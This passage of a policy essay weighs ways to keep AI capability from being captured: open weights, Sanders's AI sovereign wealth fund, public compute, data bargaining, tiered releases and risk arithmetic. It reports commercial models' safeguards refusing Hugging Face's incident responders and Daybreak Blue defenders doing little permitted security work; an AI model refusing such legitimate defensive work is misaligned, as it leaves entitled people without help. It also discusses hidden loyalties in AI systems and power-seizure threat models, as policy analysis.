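| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone, through competing hosts | Users decide about their own copy, the developer about the next model | Hosts and companies that build on the model |
| Covenant-72B | As with open weights, since Covenant AI published it | As with open weights | Covenant AI designed the run | Participants earned TAO |
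| Agora | Each participant holds one part | Through the network | Pluralis, so far | Contributors, if the plan works |
| Bittensor | Depends on the subnet | Depends on the subnet | Mostly large holders of TAO | Mostly large holders of TAO |

Agora shows how these goals can conflict. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own a model together and earn money from it, which works only if nobody can take a free copy, so they are developing models whose complete weights no participant can extract. Such a model would spread income but give nobody a copy to keep if the network failed or shut them out. In the 2026 run, Pluralis hosted the program that admitted new machines and the services that saved the model's progress. That presumably let the company assemble a complete copy even though the contributors could not.

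Open weights currently do the most to prevent capture, because they give outsiders a capable model that nobody can withdraw. They don't help when a developer never releases its model. Decentralised training can't yet provide a substitute for those unreleased models, because the models it produces are years behind the frontier.

Open weights and decentralised training might work better together. If companies stopped publishing weights, the public wouldn't have to start again with something like Covenant-72B. They could take the last good open model and improve it with reinforcement learning on many people's computers, as Prime Intellect tried with INTELLECT-2. Whether they could stay close enough to the frontier to matter would depend on how much compute they could gather and who would pay for it.

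## Would public or shared ownership spread power, or move it to the state?

Published weights give outsiders a copy of a model, but the developer still decides what to build next and whether to publish it. Supporters of public ownership want outsiders to share in those decisions, or at least in the profits. Most of their plans rely on a government to hold the shares or run the computers, but a head of state might also capture AI capability. Whether a plan spreads power therefore depends on who casts the public's votes and who can appoint and dismiss those people.

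### Half of every large AI company

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. The companies would pay in shares, and a public fund would own half of each one.

The companies would have to create new shares for this. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the fund. Whenever the company later issued a share to an investor or an employee, it would owe the fund one more.

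This would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose a company worth $900 billion, half of which belongs to the fund, sells new shares for $100 billion. The company is now worth $1 trillion, and the new investors own a tenth of it. The fund still owns half, so its stake rises from $450 billion to $500 billion although it paid nothing. The earlier private owners keep 40%, and their stake falls from $450 billion to $400 billion. Because they lose $1 to the fund for every $2 the company raises, they would have a strong reason to borrow instead or to build fewer data centres. Sanders might accept that, since he wants Americans to be able to slow AI down.

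In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year. Congress would have to approve each payment, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. The money would therefore have to come mainly from dividends. Because the fund would own half of the companies' shares and private shareholders the rest, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Anthropic, for one, was still losing money in 2025. The fund's managers might choose to sell some shares, but each sale would reduce the fund's votes.

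Sanders's office cites Norway's fund as a precedent, but Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. Prospect points out that Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, partly to depend less on oil.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman would separate clouds from models. Google would presumably have to part with its search engine, but it could keep its chips, data centres and Gemini together, because the bill counts all three as AI. The separated AI company could still use its computers to favour its own models.

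### Who would cast the public's votes?

Sanders aims to share control as well as income. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he says the government could use its votes and board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". The fund would receive half of every class of share. The levy would therefore weaken the control that Anthropic's founders hold through special classes of shares, whereas forcing Amazon and Google to sell their stakes would not.

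A fund with exactly half the votes can block a proposal that needs a majority, but can't pass one alone. If a company's founders have 60% of the votes before the levy and other shareholders have 40%, the fund has 50% afterwards, the founders 30% and the others 20%. The founders can then pass nothing without the fund, while the fund can win a vote with the support of just one other shareholder.

Public directors would also know more about the company than an outside regulator. If a chief executive kept a private version of the best model, the directors could demand the records and refuse to approve the arrangement. The bill would let them put public safety ahead of profit without being liable to shareholders. They might not be able to dismiss the chief executive, though, unless a director from the private side joined them. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a proposal from Michigan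 Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, would go further and have the public appoint or elect one more than half of the directors at every frontier developer.

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its directors. The president would appoint all seven with the Senate's approval, picking four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. Both leaders normally belong to the majority party in their chamber, though Sanders's office calls their lists bipartisan. They would have to consult a senior member of the other party about five of the seats but could ignore the advice. No more than four commissioners could come from one party, but the other three might be independents who usually agree with that party.

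Sanders's bill would let the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after he introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer give this protection to members of any commission that uses executive power, for example by making rules for private companies or suing them.

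Sanders's commission would do neither of those things. Its defenders could argue that it is an investor, like the manager of a pension fund. A court might reply that it uses public power to direct private companies on instructions from Congress. The Supreme Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", but a new commission would have no such tradition.

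If commissioners lost their protection from dismissal, the president could remove those who opposed him. He would need the Senate's approval to replace them, but the bill doesn't set a minimum number of commissioners for a decision. If he dismissed five, the other two could perhaps keep voting half the shares of every large AI company.

Congress could guard against this with two rules that the Congressional Research Service describes. It could require a minimum number of members present, so that mass dismissals would stop the commission from acting. It could also require more than a simple majority. If a decision needed five votes out of seven, the four commissioners from one party would have to persuade at least one other commissioner.

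The American Action Forum also objects that the fund would own shares in every competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have different owners, who want different things. Under the bill, one commission would choose directors at all three. The commission would be barred from coordinating how competing companies behave, but its directors would have to pursue the same goals at each company, and the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. This matters for capture because rival developers can check one another. A hidden loyalty in one company's model is harder to conceal if a competitor has a strong reason to look for it.

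### Small stakes without control

OpenAI has proposed sharing income instead. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company wants a "Public Wealth Fund" that would benefit every citizen, including those with no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

A more concrete offer became public in July 2026. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered talks about OpenAI giving shares to the government. According to Prospect, Altman suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI later sought, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If the government paid out 5% of that amount each year, each American would get about $10 a year.

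Prospect suspects that Altman sees the stake as insurance, because a government that owns AI shares has less reason to regulate the companies strictly. Kimball (2026) similarly warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with a large stake would want to keep the companies from ever failing. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue a company, but Congress could still do so with other money.

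A larger public stake in AI companies could give the public more influence within them, but the public would also lose more if regulation reduced their value. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains when AI companies do well even if it owns none of them. A 5% stake would add to that interest. With a 50% stake, a safety rule that reduced the companies' value by $100 billion would cost the public fund $50 billion, and voters might notice smaller payments.

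*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes ways to reduce this conflict. A separate fund would hold the shares, not a ministry that regulates or buys AI. The shares would carry few or no votes, and any public directors would be independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate. Companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law in return for the shares. These limits would make it harder for a government to control a company through its shares, but for the same reason they would do nothing to stop the company's own leaders from capturing AI capability.

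Congress could also raise the money through taxes without holding any shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden proposed a new excise tax and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Both would spend at least some of the money on workers.

President Trump has bought stakes in companies without a law like Sanders's. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares, or for rights to acquire them, for a total of about $30 billion. The largest chip-industry deal gave the government 9.9% of Intel but no board seat. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of the deals was untested, and nobody manages the whole portfolio.

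*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) supports public stakes because they could give people a say in how AI changes work and public life, but it criticizes Trump's deals for involving little or no public debate. In Intel's case, the Commerce Department demanded shares as it wound up a grant from the previous administration. The government could use the same method on an AI developer that needs federal contracts or permits. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Trump answered "I might" when TIME magazine asked him about investing in the two companies.

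### Public computers and public models

A government can also build computers and let researchers use them. If the researchers publish their models, anyone can keep a copy and use it, and no company can take that away.

Switzerland has gone furthest with this. In September 2025 two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published weights, data and training methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

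6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

or more than twice the compute of Marin, Stanford's open model. But xAI used about 80 times as much for Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus.

The European Union's plans are larger. In 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion to help build "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each gigafactory could train far larger models than Apertus, but Europe's researchers and start-ups would have to share its chips. xAI's Colossus data centre already had about 200,000 chips in 2025, all for one company.

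American programmes are more modest. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on computers that government agencies and companies provide. California's SB 53 revived CalCompute, the public cloud proposed in SB 1047, but only set up a group to plan it.

Public computers on this scale can support a research commons, a shared stock of computers, data and published methods that anyone can build on. They can't produce a rival to the best private models. But the commons would train people who understand large models and don't depend on a developer for their careers. Those people could examine open models for hidden loyalties, advise a court or staff a regulator, even if their own models were two years behind the best private ones.

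The officials who run a public computer could still refuse computing time to critics of the government. That would be harder if different governments or universities ran several centres. In India, the government could also profit from the success of a developer it supplies with computing power. Kalash mentions reports that it may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company that has received public support.

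### Bargaining over data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose collective bargaining to strengthen the people whose writing, pictures and research AI developers use, because a single supplier has almost no power. Suppose 1,000 publishers report much the same news. If one withdraws its articles, a developer can get the same facts from the others, so that publisher's permission might be worth only $10,000. Losing all 1,000 might cost the developer $100 million. Publishers who negotiate separately can get at most $10 million in total, but if they act together and can withhold their work, they can ask for up to $100 million.

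A group with that much bargaining power could ask for more than money. It might demand cheap access to the finished model, or a ban on using its members' work for surveillance. The ban would give the group a limited say in how that work is used.

Developers can resist collective bargaining because they already hold copies of most older text, and reinforcement learning makes them less dependent on new text. A member could also leave the bargaining group to make a better deal alone. Bargaining is therefore more promising as a way to share income than as a way to restrain a company that is pulling ahead.

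The group would not be part of the state, which is an advantage if the fear is that a president will capture AI capability. But it would need an exemption from cartel law, which a hostile government could withdraw.

Local groups, such as a union or a town, could also run their own copies of an open model under rules their members choose, and nobody outside the group could change those rules. But the members would have no say over the developer's newer models.

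### An international owner

Several governments could own a public AI project together to keep any one of them from controlling it. Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model. Countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%.

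Weighted votes give the strongest country a reason to join, because it keeps more influence than it would with one vote among many. Suppose an AI project had the same 40% limit and needed a two-thirds majority for important decisions, such as who may use its best model. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a decision, but it would need members with another 27% to pass one.

Voting rights don't give members physical control of the computers, however. If the data centres were all in the United States, a president could send in troops to seize them, and the other members could only protest. Members could spread the data centres and copies of the model weights over several countries, so that no single country could seize the only copy. The project might also absorb competing developers, and members would then have to rely on agreements for the protection against capture that competition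 had provided.

### Would the safeguards last?

A government could take control of AI without owning shares, by passing a law or using emergency powers, as the leader does in Forethought's story of a coup from above. Public ownership would give it a less noticeable way, because voting its shares and appointing directors look like ordinary business. The table lists who could undo each arrangement or use it for their own purposes.

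| Arrangement | What it mainly spreads | Who could undo it or take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Income and decision rights | Congress, or a president who can dismiss the commissioners |
| Small non-voting stakes | Income | Congress, or officials who renegotiate the terms with the company |
| Public computers and open models | Access and possession | The government that pays for the computers, but nobody can recall published models |
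| Bargaining over data | Income and a few decision rights | Competition authorities, or members who leave |
| An international project | Decision rights | The members together, or the country that hosts the computers |

Independent trustees are the usual safeguard proposed against state control, but their independence is itself a rule about what a president may do, and that rule has become weaker since the Supreme Court's decision. Limits on voting rights are a little stronger because changing them requires the company's agreement as well as the government's. But a company that depends on federal contracts and permits may find it hard to refuse a change the government wants.

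Dividing ownership among several public bodies would do more to spread power. Suppose Congress gave each of the 50 states 1% of every large AI company instead of giving 50% to one federal fund. A president could not dismiss the people who voted those shares, and would have to win over dozens of state governments to control half the votes. Congress could try to take the shares back, but it would probably have to pay for them. But 50 owners would also find it harder to unite against a chief executive, because they would have to agree quickly and some would be reluctant to oppose a company whose next data centre they wanted.

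None of the American plans had become law by late 2026. Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee and was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a second bill that relies on conduct rules and a new regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until new safety rules were in place, and require a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve such systems before deployment.

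Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders will have to introduce them again. President Trump could veto the fund bill, and if it became law, he would choose commissioners from the congressional leaders' lists.

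## What dangers does spreading capability create, and which rules does it still need?

Break-ups, open weights and public ownership all aim to spread AI capability, or a say over it, more widely. Whether that makes people safer depends on what one person can do with the capability and whether others who have it could stop them.

### Harms that need a lead and harms that don't

As more people hold an AI capability, solo misuse becomes more likely and domination usually becomes less likely. Solo misuse includes using AI to design a dangerous virus, which would spread even if a thousand other people had the same model. Domination, such as seizing control of a country, requires better AI than others have, because people with equally good AI could discover the plan and resist it.

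A short formula shows how quickly the risk of solo misuse adds up. If each of n holders independently has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1%, ten holders give a yearly chance of about 1%, and 1,000 holders give about 63%.

The formula treats all holders as equally dangerous, though a hospital is much less likely to misuse a model than a criminal gang. It also assumes that nobody stops an attempt. If other holders used their own AI to stop 90% of attempts, the chance with 1,000 holders would fall from 63% to about 10%. They would have to stop 99% to bring it down to 1%, the level for ten holders with no defence. That might be possible against malicious software, because one update can protect millions of computers, but it is much harder against a virus that infects people.

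Nobody knows the value of p. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models people had in 2025, but little evidence about more capable ones.

Domination needs a different calculation. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance a year of trying to seize power, and each of the others independently has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. The chance that somebody succeeds is roughly

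n × 1% × 0.5^(n − 1)

The table compares this with solo misuse at 0.1% per holder.

| Holders | Yearly chance of solo misuse | Yearly chance of domination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | Close to 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Close to 0 |

These percentages are invented, but they show how a handful of holders could be safer than either one or a thousand. They also show why a single rival may not help, since it stops the leader half the time but might try to seize power itself.

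The result depends heavily on how well holders can check one another. If each holder had only a 10% chance of stopping another's attempt, the chance of a successful takeover would be 2.7% with twenty holders, higher than with a single holder. Rivals that colluded would not check one another at all.

### One Western project or several?

Some people want to merge the West's leading AI developers into one project, which would leave AI capability with the fewest possible holders. Forethought compares the dangers of having one project with those of having several, covering racing, security and concentrated power.

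Companies in a race have reason to hurry and neglect safety, and merging them would remove some of that pressure. But rivals also have reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, so that they look more responsible than their competitors.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project that pooled the West's computers might get further ahead, and when AI becomes dangerous, a country with a longer lead can slow down without being overtaken. But China might merge its own developers in response, and the Western project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had set it up to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

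Security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights also gains its capability. A single merged project would have fewer systems to protect and could get the government's best help. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign states might attack it harder and sooner. Forethought thinks a merger would probably keep the weights from less capable thieves, but is less confident that it would keep them from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have more reason to try.

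A merger would concentrate power, because no competitor would push the merged project to sell its best models. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

Forethought calls it "very unclear" whether merging AI projects would be good or bad, but guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This guess depends on governments being able to protect several projects from theft and stop them from racing dangerously. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing.

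The assumption about racing looks weaker than it did when Forethought published the paper in 2024. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause and blamed competition, and Congress has not passed a law requiring all developers to pause together. This strengthens the case for regulating several projects at least as much as the case for merging them.

Some designs fall between a single central project and many separate ones. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or developers could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

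### Who should get which capability?

The right number of holders for a model that can plan an election campaign differs from the right number for one that can design a weapon. Forethought's 2025 report on coups therefore recommends a different degree of sharing for each capability.

| Capability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and making weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it | Wide release could arm terrorists and hostile states |
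| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, and others later | Defenders need time to repair weaknesses |
| AI research | Several teams of employees, auditors and outside evaluators | A small group that was far ahead could hide loyalties in AI systems |
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public, wherever possible | Wide use is mostly beneficial, and sole access could help someone take power |

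None of these should belong to one person or a small clique. Forethought warns that if everyone is banned from using a capability, the ban must be impossible to get round, because a single insider who evaded it would have exclusive access.

Some capabilities are too dangerous to publish but would give too much power to anyone who held them alone. Forethought would share these with a range of trusted outsiders, such as auditors, legislators from several parties and officials of friendly governments. They would get the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. If that were too risky, they would at least see records of how insiders used the system.

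Choosing recipients carefully keeps the risk low that one of them will misuse the capability on its own. If twenty well-guarded institutions each had a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster each year, the combined risk would be about 0.2% a year. But whoever chooses the institutions has great power. A president could fill the list with loyal officials and still claim to have shared the capability, so the law would have to name some recipients the president can't replace, such as opposition leaders in the legislature.

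Recipients also need enough compute to use the model. A developer might run a million copies while an opposition party could afford ten. Forethought notes that exclusive access can persist even when everyone has the same model. A duty to share would therefore need to include computing time or money to pay for it.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026, developers partly followed Forethought's advice on hacking, though they chose who got access themselves. By May, Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to around 50 partner organisations, according to TechTarget's *For CISOs, dawn of OpenAI Daybreak brings good and bad news*.

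Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, a month after pausing it over safety concerns. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Security professionals can apply to a programme called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for people who test systems by attacking them with permission.

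In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding and repairing software weaknesses, and offered it first to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also prepared repairs for 948 possible flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, at a reported cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each.

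An attacker with the same model could presumably have found those flaws for a similar price. This is the best argument for giving defenders a head start, because attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired. A dangerous virus is different, since knowing how to make it doesn't remove the danger.

Defenders have only a short head start, because open models catch up at hacking within months. Attackers can then download one and remove its safeguards. Defenders may not repair their systems in time. Eric Parizo, a security analyst, told TechTarget that testing and installing repairs was "still a largely manual process" at most organisations.

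A head start also helps only the defenders who get it. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse equipped than attackers using open models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's figures from August, which nobody outside the company has verified, appear to support the complaint. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the general model carried out 1.5% of vulnerability-research requests, the Blue tier 2.0% and the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. On those figures, approved defenders in the Blue tier could do hardly more of this work than ordinary customers.

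OpenAI says that thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, and its *Daybreak* page lists $1 billion in credits for defenders. Access is far from exclusive, but OpenAI decides who may join, which tier they get and whether they can stay, while its own staff can use the strongest version. A company with that discretion could turn away a competitor or a critic and give safety as the reason.

A few rules could make this kind of restriction less useful to a group trying to capture AI capability. They could require the developer to publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal. Applicants could appeal to an outside body with the power to order the developer to grant access. Approved users would have access that the company couldn't withdraw at will. In return, they would accept identity checks and monitoring of the kind OpenAI has added for GPT-6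 Cyber. A developer can't monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own computers.

### A defender that safeguards shut out

Hugging Face discovered how restricted access can fail when it investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse records of the attack with leading models, through commercial services. This meant submitting many real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune.

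The team switched to Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The team says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

This is one company's account of one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Still, it shows that having a copy of a model can protect people when access to other models fails. Hugging Face needed a model that nobody could stop it from using, even if it wasn't the best one. Attackers could also download GLM-5.2, so this case isn't enough to decide how widely developers should release stronger models.

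Developers could reduce the problem by approving emergency responders in advance, since applying for approval during an attack is little help. Large companies and security firms would probably register, but a small charity that never expected an attack would not. It would need either an open model or help from someone already approved.

### Opening models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle way between publishing every model's weights and publishing none. The more dangerous a model proves in tests, the fewer people could download it. Most models would stay open to everyone. A frontier model above a safety threshold might go only to researchers who had passed identity and security checks, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet people who want patient data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them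 the weights.

Letting vetted researchers download a model carries different risks from letting them use it in a sandbox. A researcher who downloads a model can leak it, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA. A sandbox avoids that danger and lets its operator monitor use, but the operator can also shut researchers out. Holding their own copy therefore better helps outsiders resist a group that has captured AI capability.

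Tiers also work only if every capable developer observes them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. If five companies reach a dangerous capability and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Voluntary standards are therefore weak protection. A national law would help, but the strongest open models come from China, so the tiers would also need an international agreement.

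Developers might instead build safeguards into the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe training a model to resist tampering, encrypting parts of it, and "unlearning", which is meant to delete dangerous knowledge. They consider all three methods immature. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it to.

They also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them, and accept that withholding such models may be safest. But a few developers would then have the most powerful models, so a tiered system would need Forethought's kind of sharing, in which outsiders can use or inspect a model without getting their own copy.

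### When half a reform is worse than none

Spreading capability and securing it can each disappoint when done alone. Suppose a government can raise the number of holders from one to twenty, and can also pass a security law that cuts each holder's chance of solo misuse from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the chances of domination follow the same formula as before, the results are:

| Policy | Solo misuse | Domination | Total |
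|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, no security law | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| One holder, security law | 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Twenty holders, no security law | 2% | Close to 0 | 2% |
| Twenty holders, security law | 0.2% | Close to 0 | 0.2% |

The security law alone hardly reduces the total and spreading capability alone nearly doubles it, but together they cut it by about four-fifths. Economists call this the problem of the second best, where fixing one of several problems can make the overall result worse.

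A rule can backfire in the same way. Under these formulas, five developers have a total risk of about 0.8%. If an expensive safety law halved each developer's chance of solo misuse but drove four of them out of business, the total risk would rise to about 1.05%, because nobody would be left to check the survivor.

The totals weight both harms equally, but one may be worse than the other. If domination is more than about twice as bad as a typical case of solo misuse, having twenty holders without a security law is better than having one. A permanent dictatorship could easily be that much worse than a large cyberattack, but it may not be that much worse than an engineered pandemic. People who agree on every percentage could therefore still disagree about whether to spread capability before the security rules are ready.

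*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI systems as a fourth power in society, beside people, states and companies, and uses the American constitution as a model for combining measures. It would spread some functions widely. Open, public and private developers would compete, and communities could refuse to have AI systems used on them. It would centralize other functions through a ban on AI in certain decisions, such as criminal sentences, and an oversight body that could demand evidence.

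They argue that "no single lever rebalances power alone", because companies and governments adapt to each new measure. Officials would therefore track signs of shifting power, such as market concentration, and move functions between central and local bodies when the shift went too far. If AI created a sudden danger, for example, officials might centralise control temporarily.

This flexibility creates a danger, because a president could use an emergency to centralise AI and then keep it centralised. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognise that emergency powers tend to last, and suggest laws that expire unless legislators renew them. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and nobody decides anything. Their proposal is an untested framework, and it gives no numerical thresholds for when officials should step in.

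### A developer six months ahead

An example helps show how rules and structures work together. Suppose a developer finishes a model six months ahead of its nearest rival. The model can break into most computer networks and do most AI research, and the chief executive decides to keep it inside the company.

Under conduct rules alone, the developer has to report the model, admit auditors and require two people to approve any sensitive use. The regulator soon learns about the lead, and the chief executive can't easily use the model in secret. But the lead itself is legal, and if the model doubles the speed of the developer's research while its rivals continue at their old pace, the lead grows from six months of progress to eighteen within a year. The auditors then have to examine a system far more capable than their own tools, and no rival can help them.

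A structural measure could limit the lead directly. Forethought suggests making a leading developer sell its rivals the weights of models trained with ten times less effective compute than its best one. Whether this would help can be estimated from Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that a leader's effective compute grows fourteenfold a year. A lead of six months is then a factor of

14^0.5 = 3.7

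A tenfold gap in effective compute corresponds to about ten and a half months. The duty to sell models would not help rivals at first, because they would already have better models than the ones on sale. Later, it would hold the lead at ten and a half months instead of eighteen. To hold the lead at three months, the law would have to require the sale of models trained with about half the leader's effective compute.

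Without conduct rules, the developer could defeat this measure by hiding its best model and offering weights based on a weaker one. Rivals might also store the weights carelessly. If a thief copied a model that was good at hacking, the model would spread to people nobody had chosen to receive it.

When a reporting duty is combined with a sale of model weights, the regulator learns from the reports which model to measure from, and the sale keeps rivals close enough to the leader to help check its systems. Buyers must meet a security standard before they receive any weights. The people who protect power stations, hospitals and the developers get the hacking tools first, and applications open to others by a set date.

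A law that forces developers to sell their work after three months would lead them to invest less in research unless the price is high enough, and a very high price would exclude smaller rivals. The law would probably not require sales to Chinese companies, so it would not reduce a lead over China.

Reporting also gives the regulator a detailed picture of every leading developer, which would be useful to a president who wanted to take them over. Sending the same reports to legislators from several parties would make a takeover harder to hide. The law also has to be in force before any developer gets ahead, because a six-month lead could double or triple while a court decided whether the developer had to comply.
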